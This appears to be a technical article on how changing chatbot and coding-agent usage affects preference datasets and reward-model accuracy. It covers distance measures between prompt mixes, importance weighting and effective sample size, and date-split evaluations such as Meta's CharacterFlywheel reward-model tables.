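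Codex has also spread beyond programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June. About 20% were knowledge workers producing things like reports, spreadsheets and contracts, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts the combined weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT for Work at more than 40 million in October. The two totals can't be compared to measure how many more people delegate tasks, because they cover different products and the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July. That merger also makes product names less reliable for telling agentic use from chat.

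Movement between products helps explain how technical help could fall to 4.6% of messages on consumer ChatGPT while coding grew quickly elsewhere. A programmer who pasted 20 error messages a day into ChatGPT in 2024 might now give Codex three tasks a day and use ChatGPT only for questions unrelated to coding. The consumer statistics omit Codex, so they would show this person's coding messages falling from 20 a day to none, even if the person were producing much more code.

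Coding's share of ChatGPT requests also fell because other requests grew, and this effect cannot be separated from the move to coding agents using the published figures. Either way, a dataset drawn only from consumer ChatGPT would contain little coding, and one drawn only from Codex would be mostly software work. A company that uses one reward model for both products needs prompts from each.

### Longer tasks with fewer instructions

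People have also started to hand over larger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues had a language model read requests to Codex and estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more. By May 2026 this had risen to 70.2%. The share who sent at least one task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

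These percentages count users by their most demanding request of the month, so they would rise even if people just used Codex more often. If 2% of requests were eight-hour tasks, someone who sent five requests would have about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sent fifteen would have a 26% chance. A model also made the estimates from prompts in a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data. The increase from 2.1% to 25.6% is large enough that tasks have very likely become longer, but the typical request did not become twelve times as long.

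Long tasks tend to come at the start of a session. The opening message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour, since people often describe the main job first and then ask for corrections. A preference dataset built from one random message per session would contain many small corrections and relatively few large jobs.

A typical Claude Code session contains about four prompts from the user. Anthropic found that Claude responds to each prompt by taking about ten actions, sometimes more than 100, and writing 2,400 words on average. Users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. A preference pair for such a session would therefore mostly compare choices the user never specified, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

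The amount of work per prompt also depends on the user's expertise. A typical prompt leads to about five actions and 600 words when the user appears to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words when the user appears to be an expert. Expert sessions therefore produce more output to judge. Judging it well probably requires knowing the subject about as well as the user does, so crowdworkers recruited to compare everyday chat replies may not be able to do it.

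According to Anthropic, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The underlying requests are similar. In chat, the user might ask for an outline, reject the opening and then request a shorter draft, whereas in Claude Code the model makes those choices itself and returns a finished post.

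Users leave more to the model's judgment in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. Anthropic rated each conversation on this from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. Claude Code users also choose stronger models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model class at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Model choice doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 0.26 points among conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models alone. About two thirds of the overall gap came from users delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs.

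If a developer labeled chat and agent sessions by topic, "write a blog post" would appear in both and the prompt distribution would seem unchanged. But the responses would have changed from a series of short drafts to one long run of actions. To detect this response shift, the developer would also have to record which product each prompt came from, how many tools the model called and how much it wrote before the user replied.

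The mix of agentic work is also changing quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code use. Operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. Debugging's share fell 14 points in six months, while writing's share of consumer ChatGPT use took more than two years to fall just under 13 points. Even Claude Code sessions collected in October to reflect the rise of agents would have contained far too much debugging by April. Anthropic's figures exclude sessions that run without a person present, which are a substantial part of Claude Code's activity.

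### Preference pairs for agents

To collect a preference pair for an agent, the developer first has to decide what to compare, such as two possible next actions or two complete attempts at the task.

Comparing single actions yields many pairs from one session, but people often cannot tell which action is better. For example, opening an old log file before touching the code might look like a waste of time but later reveal the cause of a crash. Comparing complete attempts lets the judge see how things turned out, but each pair requires two full runs, in separate copies of the project so that the first run doesn't change the files the second starts from. The choice also gives little information about which actions made the better run better. A typical Claude Code session has four prompts and about ten actions for each, so around 40 actions could be responsible.

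Agent sessions also take a long time to read. At 2,400 words per turn, a four-turn session is 9,600 words, and two attempts total 19,200. At 240 words a minute, a judge would need 80 minutes to read both, and probably longer if much of the text is code. Two chat replies of 200 words each take less than two minutes. In the time it takes to read one pair of agent sessions in full, a developer could collect 48 chat pairs.

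Judges can save time by looking only at the finished work or running automatic tests on it, but they may then miss what the agent did along the way, such as deleting a file that the tests never use. The people who assign the work face the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. When users like these say they prefer one result, they may be judging a summary or the final document and have no opinion about most of the actions behind it.

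Agents also give people fewer chances to record a preference. In the blog example, a developer who asked for a choice at every turn, as Anthropic did in 2022, would get 13 comparisons from the typical chat and one from the typical Claude Code session. If the developer collected 100 chats and 100 Claude Code sessions, each with the median number of prompts, and sampled human prompts at random, only about 7% of the prompts would come from Claude Code, even though it had produced half of the blog posts. Sampling sessions first, and then prompts within them, would restore the balance.

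Old agent prompts are harder to reuse than old chat prompts, which the current policy can answer again. A policy cannot act on "Fix the failing test" without the project as it was when the user wrote the message. To reuse that prompt, the developer must have saved the files and the software they depended on, and must be able to simulate any outside service the agent called, such as a payment system or a company database. A dataset that kept only the text of each session can still be used to train a reward model to recognize which recorded attempts people preferred, but a newer policy cannot attempt the same tasks.

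## Measuring how far traffic has moved and whether reweighting can correct for it

Before paying for new judgments, a developer can compare the prompts in an old preference dataset with a sample of recent ones. This shows how far the mix of requests has moved and whether giving some of the old pairs more weight in training can make up for the change.

### Labeling both sets of prompts in the same way

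The developer first needs a set of categories. OpenAI publishes the full instructions behind its 23 labels, so anyone can apply them to their own prompts. Different language models may apply the same instructions differently, so one model should label both the old and the new prompts, even if the old ones already have labels.

Categories are most useful when they separate requests that a reward model probably scores with different accuracy. OpenAI's technical help topic may be too broad, for example, because it combines programming with arithmetic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divides work requests much more finely, into 165 activities. Narrow categories can reveal changes within broad topics, but measuring those changes reliably takes far more prompts.

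Text embeddings are an alternative to fixed labels. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering program then divides the prompts into groups. This can uncover a kind of request that nobody thought to name. The developer should form the groups from old and new prompts together, because if the groups came from the old prompts alone, each example of a new kind of request would be put in the nearest old group.

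Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who led the study of Bing Copilot users, compared Copilot with WildChat. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to assign each conversation in both datasets one of nine purposes and one of thirty subjects. Their instructions closely follow an earlier set that GPT-4 had used to label conversations, in moderate agreement with human labelers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for purpose and 0.70 for subject in that earlier test.

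Labels of that quality are good enough for comparing two periods if the classifier makes the same mistakes in both. For example, if it labels a tenth of writing prompts as practical guidance and a tenth of guidance prompts as writing in each period, the measured distance between the two mixes will be slightly too small.

### Calculating the distance

The simplest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

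TV = ½ × Σ |q − p|

Here p is a category's share of the old prompts, q is its share of the new ones, and Σ sums over all categories. The distance is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. It equals the smallest fraction of the old prompts a developer would have to replace to match the new mix.

Rijo's figures for consumer ChatGPT give shares for writing, practical guidance, technical help and multimedia. The remaining topics together went from 24.3% of messages in July 2024 to 37.1% in September 2026. In percentage points, the calculation is

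½ × (12.7 + 2.0 + 8.9 + 6.8 + 12.8) = 21.6

so the distance is 0.216. This is a lower bound, because combining categories can hide changes that cancel out. The combined group grew by 12.8 points. If information-seeking and self-expression had together gained 14.8 points while unclassified requests lost 2, the distance would be 0.236. Splitting the topics into their 23 labels could raise it further, since translation might have declined within writing while fiction grew.

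The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each mix with the average of the two, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS = ½ × Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log₂(q/m)

It also runs from 0 to 1, but it gives more weight to large relative changes in small categories. For the ChatGPT shift it is 0.054. Multimedia, which more than quadrupled from a small base, contributes 31% of that figure but only 16% of the total variation distance. Total variation is the better choice for most preference datasets because it is easier to interpret and gives a direct upper bound on lost accuracy.

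Hicke and Tomlinson's warning that WildChat overrepresents power users rests partly on this measure. WildChat's conversations differed from those of Copilot's least active users by 0.34 in purpose and 0.28 in subject, and from those of its most active users by 0.26 and 0.19. These values can't be compared with the 0.054 for ChatGPT, because the categories differ. Some software reports the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.23 for ChatGPT, so a developer tracking the measure over time has to check which version each figure uses.

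Two small samples can differ by chance even when traffic hasn't changed. If a developer drew two samples of 1,000 prompts each from the same ChatGPT traffic and sorted them into the five groups above, the average distance between them would be about 0.03. With 165 equally common categories, it would be about 0.23, more than the measured shift over two years. A developer can estimate this effect by randomly splitting the old prompts into two sets, each the same size as the samples being compared, and calculating the distance between them. Only a distance well above that level is evidence of change.

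### Finding changes inside a category

Category shares cannot show how requests change within a category. In 2024, a typical request for technical help might have been a short script that crashed. Two years later, a typical request in the same category might be a long log from an agent's failed attempt to update a website.

To find such changes, the developer can train another classifier to guess whether a prompt is old or new. It trains on equal numbers of each and then guesses the period of prompts that it has not seen. If the two sets are alike, it will be right about 50% of the time. The best accuracy any such classifier can reach is

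(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the distance between the two periods in whatever information the classifier receives. A classifier that knew only the topic would do best by guessing "old" for writing and technical help and "new" for everything else. On the ChatGPT figures, it would be right 60.8% of the time. If a classifier that read the whole prompt reached 75%, the distance would be at least 0.50, and much of the change would have to lie within topics. A better classifier might find still more.

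The classifier can be highly accurate even when the requests haven't changed in a way that matters. It might recognize old prompts because they mention GPT-4o or contain placeholders that someone substituted for names and addresses when preparing the dataset. Neither clue helps much in predicting which answer people would prefer. The developer should remove clues like these, retrain the classifier and read the prompts that it most confidently labels as new. The developer should also keep all copies of a reused template in the same set, either training or test, since otherwise the classifier can score well by memorizing the template.

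Training a separate classifier for each topic shows which topics have changed. If accuracy is 52% on translation and 80% on technical help, the technical prompts need attention first, even if their share of traffic has fallen.

### How much a changed mix can reduce accuracy

Suppose a reward model's pairwise accuracy within each category, a, stays the same while the mix changes. Its overall accuracy was Σ p × a on the old mix and is Σ q × a on the new one, so

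change in accuracy = Σ (q − p) × a

The growing categories gain a total share equal to the total variation distance, and the shrinking categories lose the same amount. The worst case is that the whole gain goes to the category with the lowest accuracy and the whole loss comes from the one with the highest. Therefore

loss of accuracy ≤ TV × (highest category accuracy − lowest category accuracy)

If the reward model's best and worst categories are 20 points apart, the shift in ChatGPT's topics, a distance of 0.216, could lower its average performance by at most 0.216 × 20 = 4.3 points. Agentic use on OpenRouter grew from 1.0% to 76.8% of tokens, a distance of 0.758, so with the same 20-point gap the drop could be as large as 15.2 points.

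With more than two categories, the loss is usually smaller than the limit, because some of the hard categories shrink too. Suppose the model is 75% accurate on writing and guidance, 70% on the combined group, 65% on technical help and 60% on multimedia. The limit is 3.2 points, but the actual loss is only 0.8, because the decline in technical help offsets part of the loss from the growth in multimedia. A developer who has labeled held-out pairs from the old dataset can calculate the actual loss instead of relying on the limit.

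The limit applies only if accuracy in each category stays the same, so it leaves out the effect of new kinds of prompt within a category. Practical guidance's share of ChatGPT messages rose by only two points. But if people seeking guidance began asking questions unlike those in the old dataset, and the model's accuracy on guidance fell by 10 points, overall accuracy would fall by another 2.8 points. The limit also leaves out changes in the answers and in people's standards. If a test on recent pairs shows a loss much larger than the limit, the change in the mix of topics can't be the main cause.

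### Giving old pairs new weights

Importance weighting adjusts an old dataset to a new mix without collecting anything. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift is the standard reference for the method. Each old pair receives a weight of q/p, its category's current share divided by its old share, and the training program multiplies the penalty for that pair by the weight. Writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of ChatGPT messages, so a writing pair from July 2024 would count as 0.63 of a pair. The average penalty over the weighted old data then matches the average over the new mix:

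Σ p × (q/p) × penalty = Σ q × penalty

Reweighting assumes that the change is a covariate shift and that every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the old data. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) state both assumptions formally in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. If a category has no old pairs, as with images in a text-only dataset, there are no examples to reweight.

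Applied to a dataset of 100,000 pairs with the July 2024 mix, the weights would be as follows.

| Topic | Old pairs | Weight of each pair | Share of training after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34,100 | 0.63 | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26,100 | 1.08 | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13,500 | 0.34 | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2,000 | 4.40 | 8.8% |
| All other topics | 24,300 | 1.53 | 37.1% |

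Unequal weights make the result noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer pairs. The effective sample size expresses this cost as the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative. For n pairs with weights w, it is (Σw)² / Σw². When the weights come from category shares, this becomes

effective sample size = n / Σ (q²/p)

For the ChatGPT shift, the sum is 0.134 + 0.303 + 0.016 + 0.387 + 0.566 = 1.406, so the 100,000 pairs count as about 71,000. If nothing had changed, the sum would be 1. Multimedia accounts for more than half of the excess over 1, although it made up only 2% of the old pairs.

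Even with an effective sample size of 71,000, the dataset can have too few pairs in one category. It has 2,000 multimedia pairs however they are weighted. If all of them concern photos of homework, reweighting will not train the reward model on pictures that users ask ChatGPT to create. The developer therefore needs to check the number of pairs in each category as well as the effective sample size.

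Agentic use on OpenRouter grew from 1.0% to 76.8%. For a category that grew this much, the sum is about 59, so 100,000 old pairs count as about 1,700. Each of the 1,000 agentic pairs gets a weight of 76.8, and each of the other 99,000 gets 0.23. The reward model would learn nearly everything about agentic use from those 1,000 pairs, including any mistakes the judges made on them.

Maia Polo and Vicente adapt an earlier theorem to relate effective sample size to a weighted model's performance on new data. The theorem puts an upper limit on how far the model's error on the new data can exceed its weighted error on the old data. Other things equal, this limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective fraction of the sample. Weighting would make the limit about 19% higher for the ChatGPT shift and almost eight times as high for the agentic one. Because the theorem gives only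 an upper limit and assumes that the weights are exactly right, it does not predict how much the error would grow.

Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that describing inputs in more detail can never raise the effective sample size, provided the weights are exact. Suppose a developer weighted prompts by topic and by nine unrelated features, such as language and length, and each had shifted as much as ChatGPT's topics did. The effective fraction would be 0.71 to the tenth power, which leaves about 3,300 of 100,000 pairs. A classifier that tells old prompts from new can supply a weight for every individual prompt, but this also reduces the effective sample size if the classifier responds to many small differences. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting the most relevant features before weighting. For preference data, these would be the features that affect which answer people prefer.

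Test sets are smaller than training sets, so uneven weights make them too imprecise sooner. A developer might use 2,000 held-out old pairs to estimate a reward model's accuracy on today's mix. After weighting for the ChatGPT shift, those pairs would be equivalent to about 1,400 equally weighted ones, and the estimate would have a standard error of just over one percentage point. After weighting for the agentic shift, they would be equivalent to only 34, and the standard error would be about seven points, which is too large to detect most changes in accuracy.

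A common compromise is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.5, the weight of a multimedia pair falls from 4.40 to 2.10 and that of a technical help pair rises from 0.34 to 0.58. This reduces noise, but the weighted data no longer matches current traffic exactly. Flattening is often sensible, particularly if the reward model is flexible enough to learn each kind of request without much weighting.

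### Weighting in reward-model research

Researchers have recently applied importance weighting to reward models, mainly to correct for response shift. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) weight each old pair by the probability that the current policy would write its two answers, divided by the probability that the old policy would. Each prompt's share appears in both parts of this ratio and cancels out, so the method does not correct for changes in prompts.

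The researchers paused the policy's training every 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model on the same old pairs with new weights, and then resumed training. They used a larger reward model instead of human judges. On post summarization, the small model Pythia 1B beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. The gain was smaller on a chatbot task with another small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which went from 66.1% to 69.5% in a single run.

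Much of this improvement probably came from a change to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, rather than from the weights. With this change, each round measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison on the summarization task, the change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%. The weights were also very mild in practice, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to a power of 0.001 to reduce noise, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

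Weights based on whole answers need this treatment because an answer contains hundreds of tokens, and small differences in the probability of each multiply into very large ratios. Topic weights, such as the 0.34 to 4.40 in the ChatGPT example, are far less extreme, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether weighting by topic would help. Weighting by answer also requires knowing how probable each old answer was under the policy that produced it, which outside researchers usually can't calculate for closed models.

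*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to answers from the current policy instead of reweighting old pairs. This sped up training on a task in which the policy had to learn when to comply with a request and when to refuse. Here too, only the answers changed, while the users' requests stayed the same.

### When to reweight and when to collect

Reweighting makes sense when every current use is well represented in the old data. When an important use is nearly absent, the developer should collect new pairs for it. Reweighting clearly suits the four text groups in the ChatGPT example, while the agentic example clearly requires new pairs. Multimedia is a borderline case because its weight is moderate but applies to only 2,000 pairs.

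Whether a weight is acceptable depends on how many pairs the category has and how varied they are. A weight of 10 may be acceptable for a category with 20,000 varied pairs, while a weight of 3 is risky for one with 200. The number of pairs matters less if they are nearly identical, which is another reason to remove repeated templates before counting.

Collecting new pairs only in an underrepresented category can raise the effective sample size by more than the number of pairs added. If the developer in the agentic example added 10,000 new agentic pairs to the 100,000 old ones, the effective sample size for the new mix would rise from about 1,700 to about 18,500. This happens because the new pairs make the weights more even, which makes the old pairs more useful too. For ChatGPT, 5,000 more multimedia pairs would raise the effective sample size by about 17,500, from 71,000 to about 88,500,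 while 5,000 pairs drawn from the old mix would raise it by only about 3,600.

A developer might instead try to save money by having the old reward model judge answers to the new prompts. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar shortcut by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one that had learned from different data. In image recognition, the strong model was less accurate than the weak labeler on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. Image labels are very different from chatbot preferences, but the risk is similar because the old reward model is least reliable on the prompts for which the developer lacks human judgments.

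### Measurement errors that look like drift

Some apparent changes in traffic come from changes in how it was measured. Changes to the classifier or sampling method are the easiest to overlook because the category names stay the same. According to Social Media Today, the 2025 ChatGPT usage paper put practical guidance at roughly 29% of use from July 2024. The Signals figure for September 2026 is 28.1%, which looks like a slight decline, but guidance rose by two percentage points within Signals.

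Even a single series can change if the company alters how it records conversations. OpenAI weights messages by day partly to correct for changes in its logging system. None of these weights exceeded 1.5 in the first release, so the effect was minor. A developer whose logs lack such a correction could relabel a few thousand prompts from before and after each logging change to see whether the shares jump on that date.

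Treating token shares as message shares can lead to the wrong decision about whether old data is still usable. Agent and coding tasks recently made up 66.5% of OpenRouter's tokens but only about 24.5% of its requests. If these tasks had made up 1% of an old dataset of 100,000 pairs, the effective sample size would be about 2,300 using the token share and 15,000 using the request share. The figure of 1,700 for agentic use calls for the same caution because it treats token shares as prompt shares.

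When work moves between products, data from one product can show the opposite of the overall trend. Suppose coding falls from 135 to 46 of every 1,000 chat requests, while the company's new agent product handles 200 coding tasks for every 1,000 chat requests. Reweighting to match chat alone would cut the weight of old coding pairs to 0.34. But coding has grown from 13.5% to 20.5% of requests across both products, so a reward model that serves both should give these pairs a weight of about 1.5.

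Automated traffic can make up much of a sample while representing few people. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 internet addresses from WildChat, about 0.2% of the total, because they had unusually many conversations or appeared to be shared networks. Those addresses accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. Templates also caused large spikes in the later data, so the study used only conversations from before September 2024. A developer should count templates and accounts as well as prompts, but should keep automated requests if the reward model has to score answers to them.

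Seasonal and weekly peaks can also produce large distances. If a developer divided Claude's requests only into personal and other uses, the weekend rise in personal use would give a distance of nearly 0.15 between a weekday and a weekend day of the same week. Comparing whole weeks from the same month in different years removes most of this effect.

A sudden jump can also reflect a lasting change in use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia's share of ChatGPT messages rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. By September the share had reached 8.8%, whereas a burst of curiosity would have faded. A developer who measured how far traffic had moved every month would have noticed the jump within weeks, and could have waited another month or two to see whether it lasted before paying for new multimedia preference pairs.

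## Testing an old reward model on newer conversations

Comparing old and new prompts shows how much a change in the mix of topics could reduce the reward model's accuracy, but it can't detect changes in the answers or in people's standards. To measure the full drop in accuracy, a developer has to test the old reward model on preference pairs that people judged after its training data ended.

### Splitting the data by date

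Developers who collect preference pairs in batches can run this test on data they already have. They set aside some pairs from every batch and use the rest for training, with one reward model trained on the batches up to January, another on the batches up to February, and so on. They then measure each model's accuracy on the pairs set aside from each batch. The results form a table with a row for each training date and a column for each test date.

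Each row shows how one model's accuracy changes on newer pairs, and each column compares several models on the same pairs. Both comparisons are necessary because one month's pairs can be harder than another's for any model. The fall in an old model's accuracy splits into two parts:

fall in accuracy = difficulty gap + retraining gain

difficulty gap = old model on old pairs − new model on new pairs

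retraining gain = new model on new pairs − old model on new pairs

If an old reward model's accuracy falls from 75% on old pairs to 65% on new ones, and a model retrained with the new pairs reaches 68% on them, then 7 points of the 10-point drop come from the new pairs being harder and 3 from the old model's lack of newer training data.

Most research on reward models uses a random split instead. For example, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used Skywork-Preference, which has no official test set, and kept 90% of it for training and 10% for testing. A random split is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it can't show whether a reward model gets worse on newer conversations. The test data comes from the same months as the training data, with the same sources of prompts, answers and judgments, so the test score would stay the same however much chatbot use changed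 afterwards. A random split of HelpSteer3 likewise would not have shown the drop that Le and colleagues found on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs.

A random split can also make a reward model look better than it is, because one conversation often yields several pairs. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the model has already trained on much of the test material. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a similar effect in judges, language models that read two answers and pick the better one. One judge was right on 81% of pairs that had new answers to questions from its training data, and on 71% of pairs where the questions were new too. Developers should therefore keep all pairs from a conversation on the same side of the split.

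### Four reward models at Meta

Few published studies test reward models by conversation date. The most direct test is in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chat characters, which people can create, share and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

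Meta wanted these conversations to be engaging, so annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were. The reward model started from the language model Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on the rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. Its input included the character's description and the conversation so far.

The annotators produced two kinds of preference pairs. For static pairs, they read an existing conversation, from internal testing or from real users, and compared possible final responses. For interactive pairs, they chatted with a character themselves and compared its responses after each turn.

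Meta trained four successive reward models, each on all the data up to a given batch. The tables show their pairwise accuracy in percent, with results on batches newer than the model's training data in bold. The last column pools all the data up to December 29.

Static pairs:

| Training data up to | Sep 23, 2024 | Oct 18, 2024 | Nov 18, 2024 | Dec 29, 2024 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 23, 2024 | 72.5 | **57.2** | **55.8** | **57.5** | 65.2 |
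| Oct 18, 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | **55.7** | **55.5** | 67.2 |
| Nov 18, 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | **61.9** | 72.0 |
| Dec 29, 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

Interactive pairs:

| Training data up to | Sep 23, 2024 | Oct 18, 2024 | Nov 18, 2024 | Dec 29, 2024 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 23, 2024 | 60.8 | **50.3** | **50.0** | **51.3** | 57.3 |
| Oct 18, 2024 | 63.4 | 64.4 | **51.0** | **52.1** | 62.7 |
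| Nov 18, 2024 | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | **54.6** | 63.2 |
| Dec 29, 2024 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 65.0 |

The September model was right on 72.5% of static pairs from its own batch. On batches dated 25, 56 and 97 days later, it was right on 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%. On interactive pairs, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Very little of this drop came from harder pairs. The October model scored 72.1% on October's static pairs, almost the same as the September model on September's. Of the 15.3 points that the September model lost in 25 days, the difficulty gap accounts for 0.4 and the retraining gain for 14.9. The retraining gain was 16.8 points for the November batch and 12.3 for the December batch.

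Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On October's static pairs, the October model scored 22.1 points above that and the September model 7.2 points, about a third as much. On October's interactive pairs, the September model scored barely above guessing.

### No steady rate of decay

Nearly all of the September model's drop in accuracy came with the first new batch. Its accuracy then stayed roughly level, and more than two months later it was still right on 57.5% of static pairs. A developer who divided the initial loss by 25 days would get 0.6 points a day and wrongly predict that the model would be no better than guessing within another 12 days.

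Comparing the other models doesn't reveal a rate of decline either. The November model scored 61.9% on static pairs from 41 days after its training data ended, better than the September model after 25 days. The October model scored 55.7% after 31 days and 55.5% after 72. Other developers therefore can't use Meta's figures to predict how many weeks a reward model will last. Scores could fall sharply and then level off if each batch contained something that earlier batches hadn't covered. Nie and colleagues similarly suggest that each batch captured fairly distinct patterns of preference.

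Later models did somewhat better on the next batch. Accuracy was 57.2%, 55.7% and then 61.9% on static pairs, and 50.3%, 51.0% and then 54.6% on interactive pairs. More varied training data may have made the November model better at scoring unfamiliar conversations, or December's conversations may have resembled November's more closely, but three results are too few to tell.

Adding newer data did not always improve accuracy on the next batch. The October model scored 55.7% on November's static pairs, compared with 55.8% for the September model, and was two points worse than the September model on December's. Only the November data clearly raised accuracy on December's pairs, from 55.5% to 61.9%.

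Once Meta added a batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72–74% for static pairs and 63–67% for interactive pairs. Accuracy on older batches stayed roughly stable. The December model scored 73.5–75.4% on all four static batches, and no model scored more than about two points below an earlier one on a batch both had trained on. Nie and colleagues attribute this stability to the consistent instructions they gave annotators throughout the period.

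The pooled column includes pairs from before a model's training data ended, so ageing can be hard to see in it. The September model scored 65.2% on all static pairs combined, but only about 57% on the batches from after its training data ended. Live conversations are always new, so the developer should report accuracy on the latest batch separately.

### How far to trust Meta's numbers

Nie and colleagues do not give the number of test pairs in each batch. With 1,000 pairs, each score would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the rise from 55.8% to 57.5% could easily be due to chance. A 15-point fall would be unlikely to be due to chance even with 200 pairs per batch.

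A more serious gap is that they do not explain how they separated test pairs from training pairs within a batch. Comparisons from the same interactive chat, or the same character's description, could appear in both sets. The scores in ordinary type would then be too high, and the retraining gain would overstate the effect of ageing. This could matter a great deal, since the difference between familiar and new questions in the experiment by Singh and colleagues was 10 points in one case.

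The bold scores largely avoid the problem, because those models had not trained on the batch. They also show a smaller benefit from recent data. On December's static pairs, the November model beat the September model by 4.4 points. The November model had also trained on more pairs, which may account for part of this difference.

Disagreement among annotators affects all the scores. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. When the test used one person's choice at random, further training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three people agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8% to as much as 71.0%. A test with noisy labels can therefore miss a real improvement, and it can hide a real loss in the same way. If a share e of the recorded choices is wrong at random, then

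measured accuracy − 50% = (true accuracy − 50%) × (1 − 2e)

If a fifth of the choices were wrong, a true fall in accuracy from 80% to 65% would appear as a fall from 68% to 59%. Such errors alone can't explain why old models scored about 50% on interactive pairs, because models trained on those batches reached at least 63%.

The conversations also changed between batches. Meta released a new version of the chatbot between each batch and the next, including version 12, which performed poorly with users. Version 9, released on September 11, let users ask for images, and version 10, released on September 30, could send one without being asked. October's batch may therefore have been the first with many such responses, although Meta did not report accuracy separately for images. The questions that annotators answered also changed as new features and problems appeared.

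The way Meta selected conversations could have added to the fall. Meta took into account their difficulty, which it estimated from a reward model's scores. If the selection favored conversations on which the current reward model was unreliable, that model would do worse on the next batch than on ordinary traffic. A change in topics alone is unlikely to have caused the fall. If the model's best and worst topics were 20 points apart, a 15.3-point fall would require the mix of topics to shift by a total variation distance of at least 0.77, more than three times the shift in ChatGPT's topics over two years.

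Preferences about social chat may also go out of date faster than preferences about factual or technical answers. Meta's annotators marked responses that repeated the same phrases across conversations, and its chatbot overused expressions such as "OMG" and "mind blown". A phrase that seemed lively in September could seem tired by December, while a correct explanation of long division would still be correct. A general assistant's reward model might therefore lose less accuracy over the same three months, but it could lose more if users suddenly started giving the assistant long agent tasks.

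### When only the answers get newer

In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the answers. They collected 20 solutions per model to difficult math problems with known answers, then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model. Weaker models, such as Gemma 2 9B, stood in for past models, and stronger ones, such as Gemma 3 12B, for future models. The stronger models were mostly newer, but the researchers grouped models by their scores on the problems, not by release date.

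The table shows results on questions the judges had not trained on. A judge had to choose the correct solution in both orders of presentation, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. The trained judges learned from examples of good judgments and from comparisons between good and bad ones.

| Judge | Untrained, weaker models' answers | Untrained, stronger models' answers | Trained on weaker, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger |
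|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on weaker models' answers lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy when tested on stronger models' answers. Judges trained on stronger models' answers were 4 to 8 points more accurate on the same test. The two training sets were the same size, so the gain didn't come from more data.

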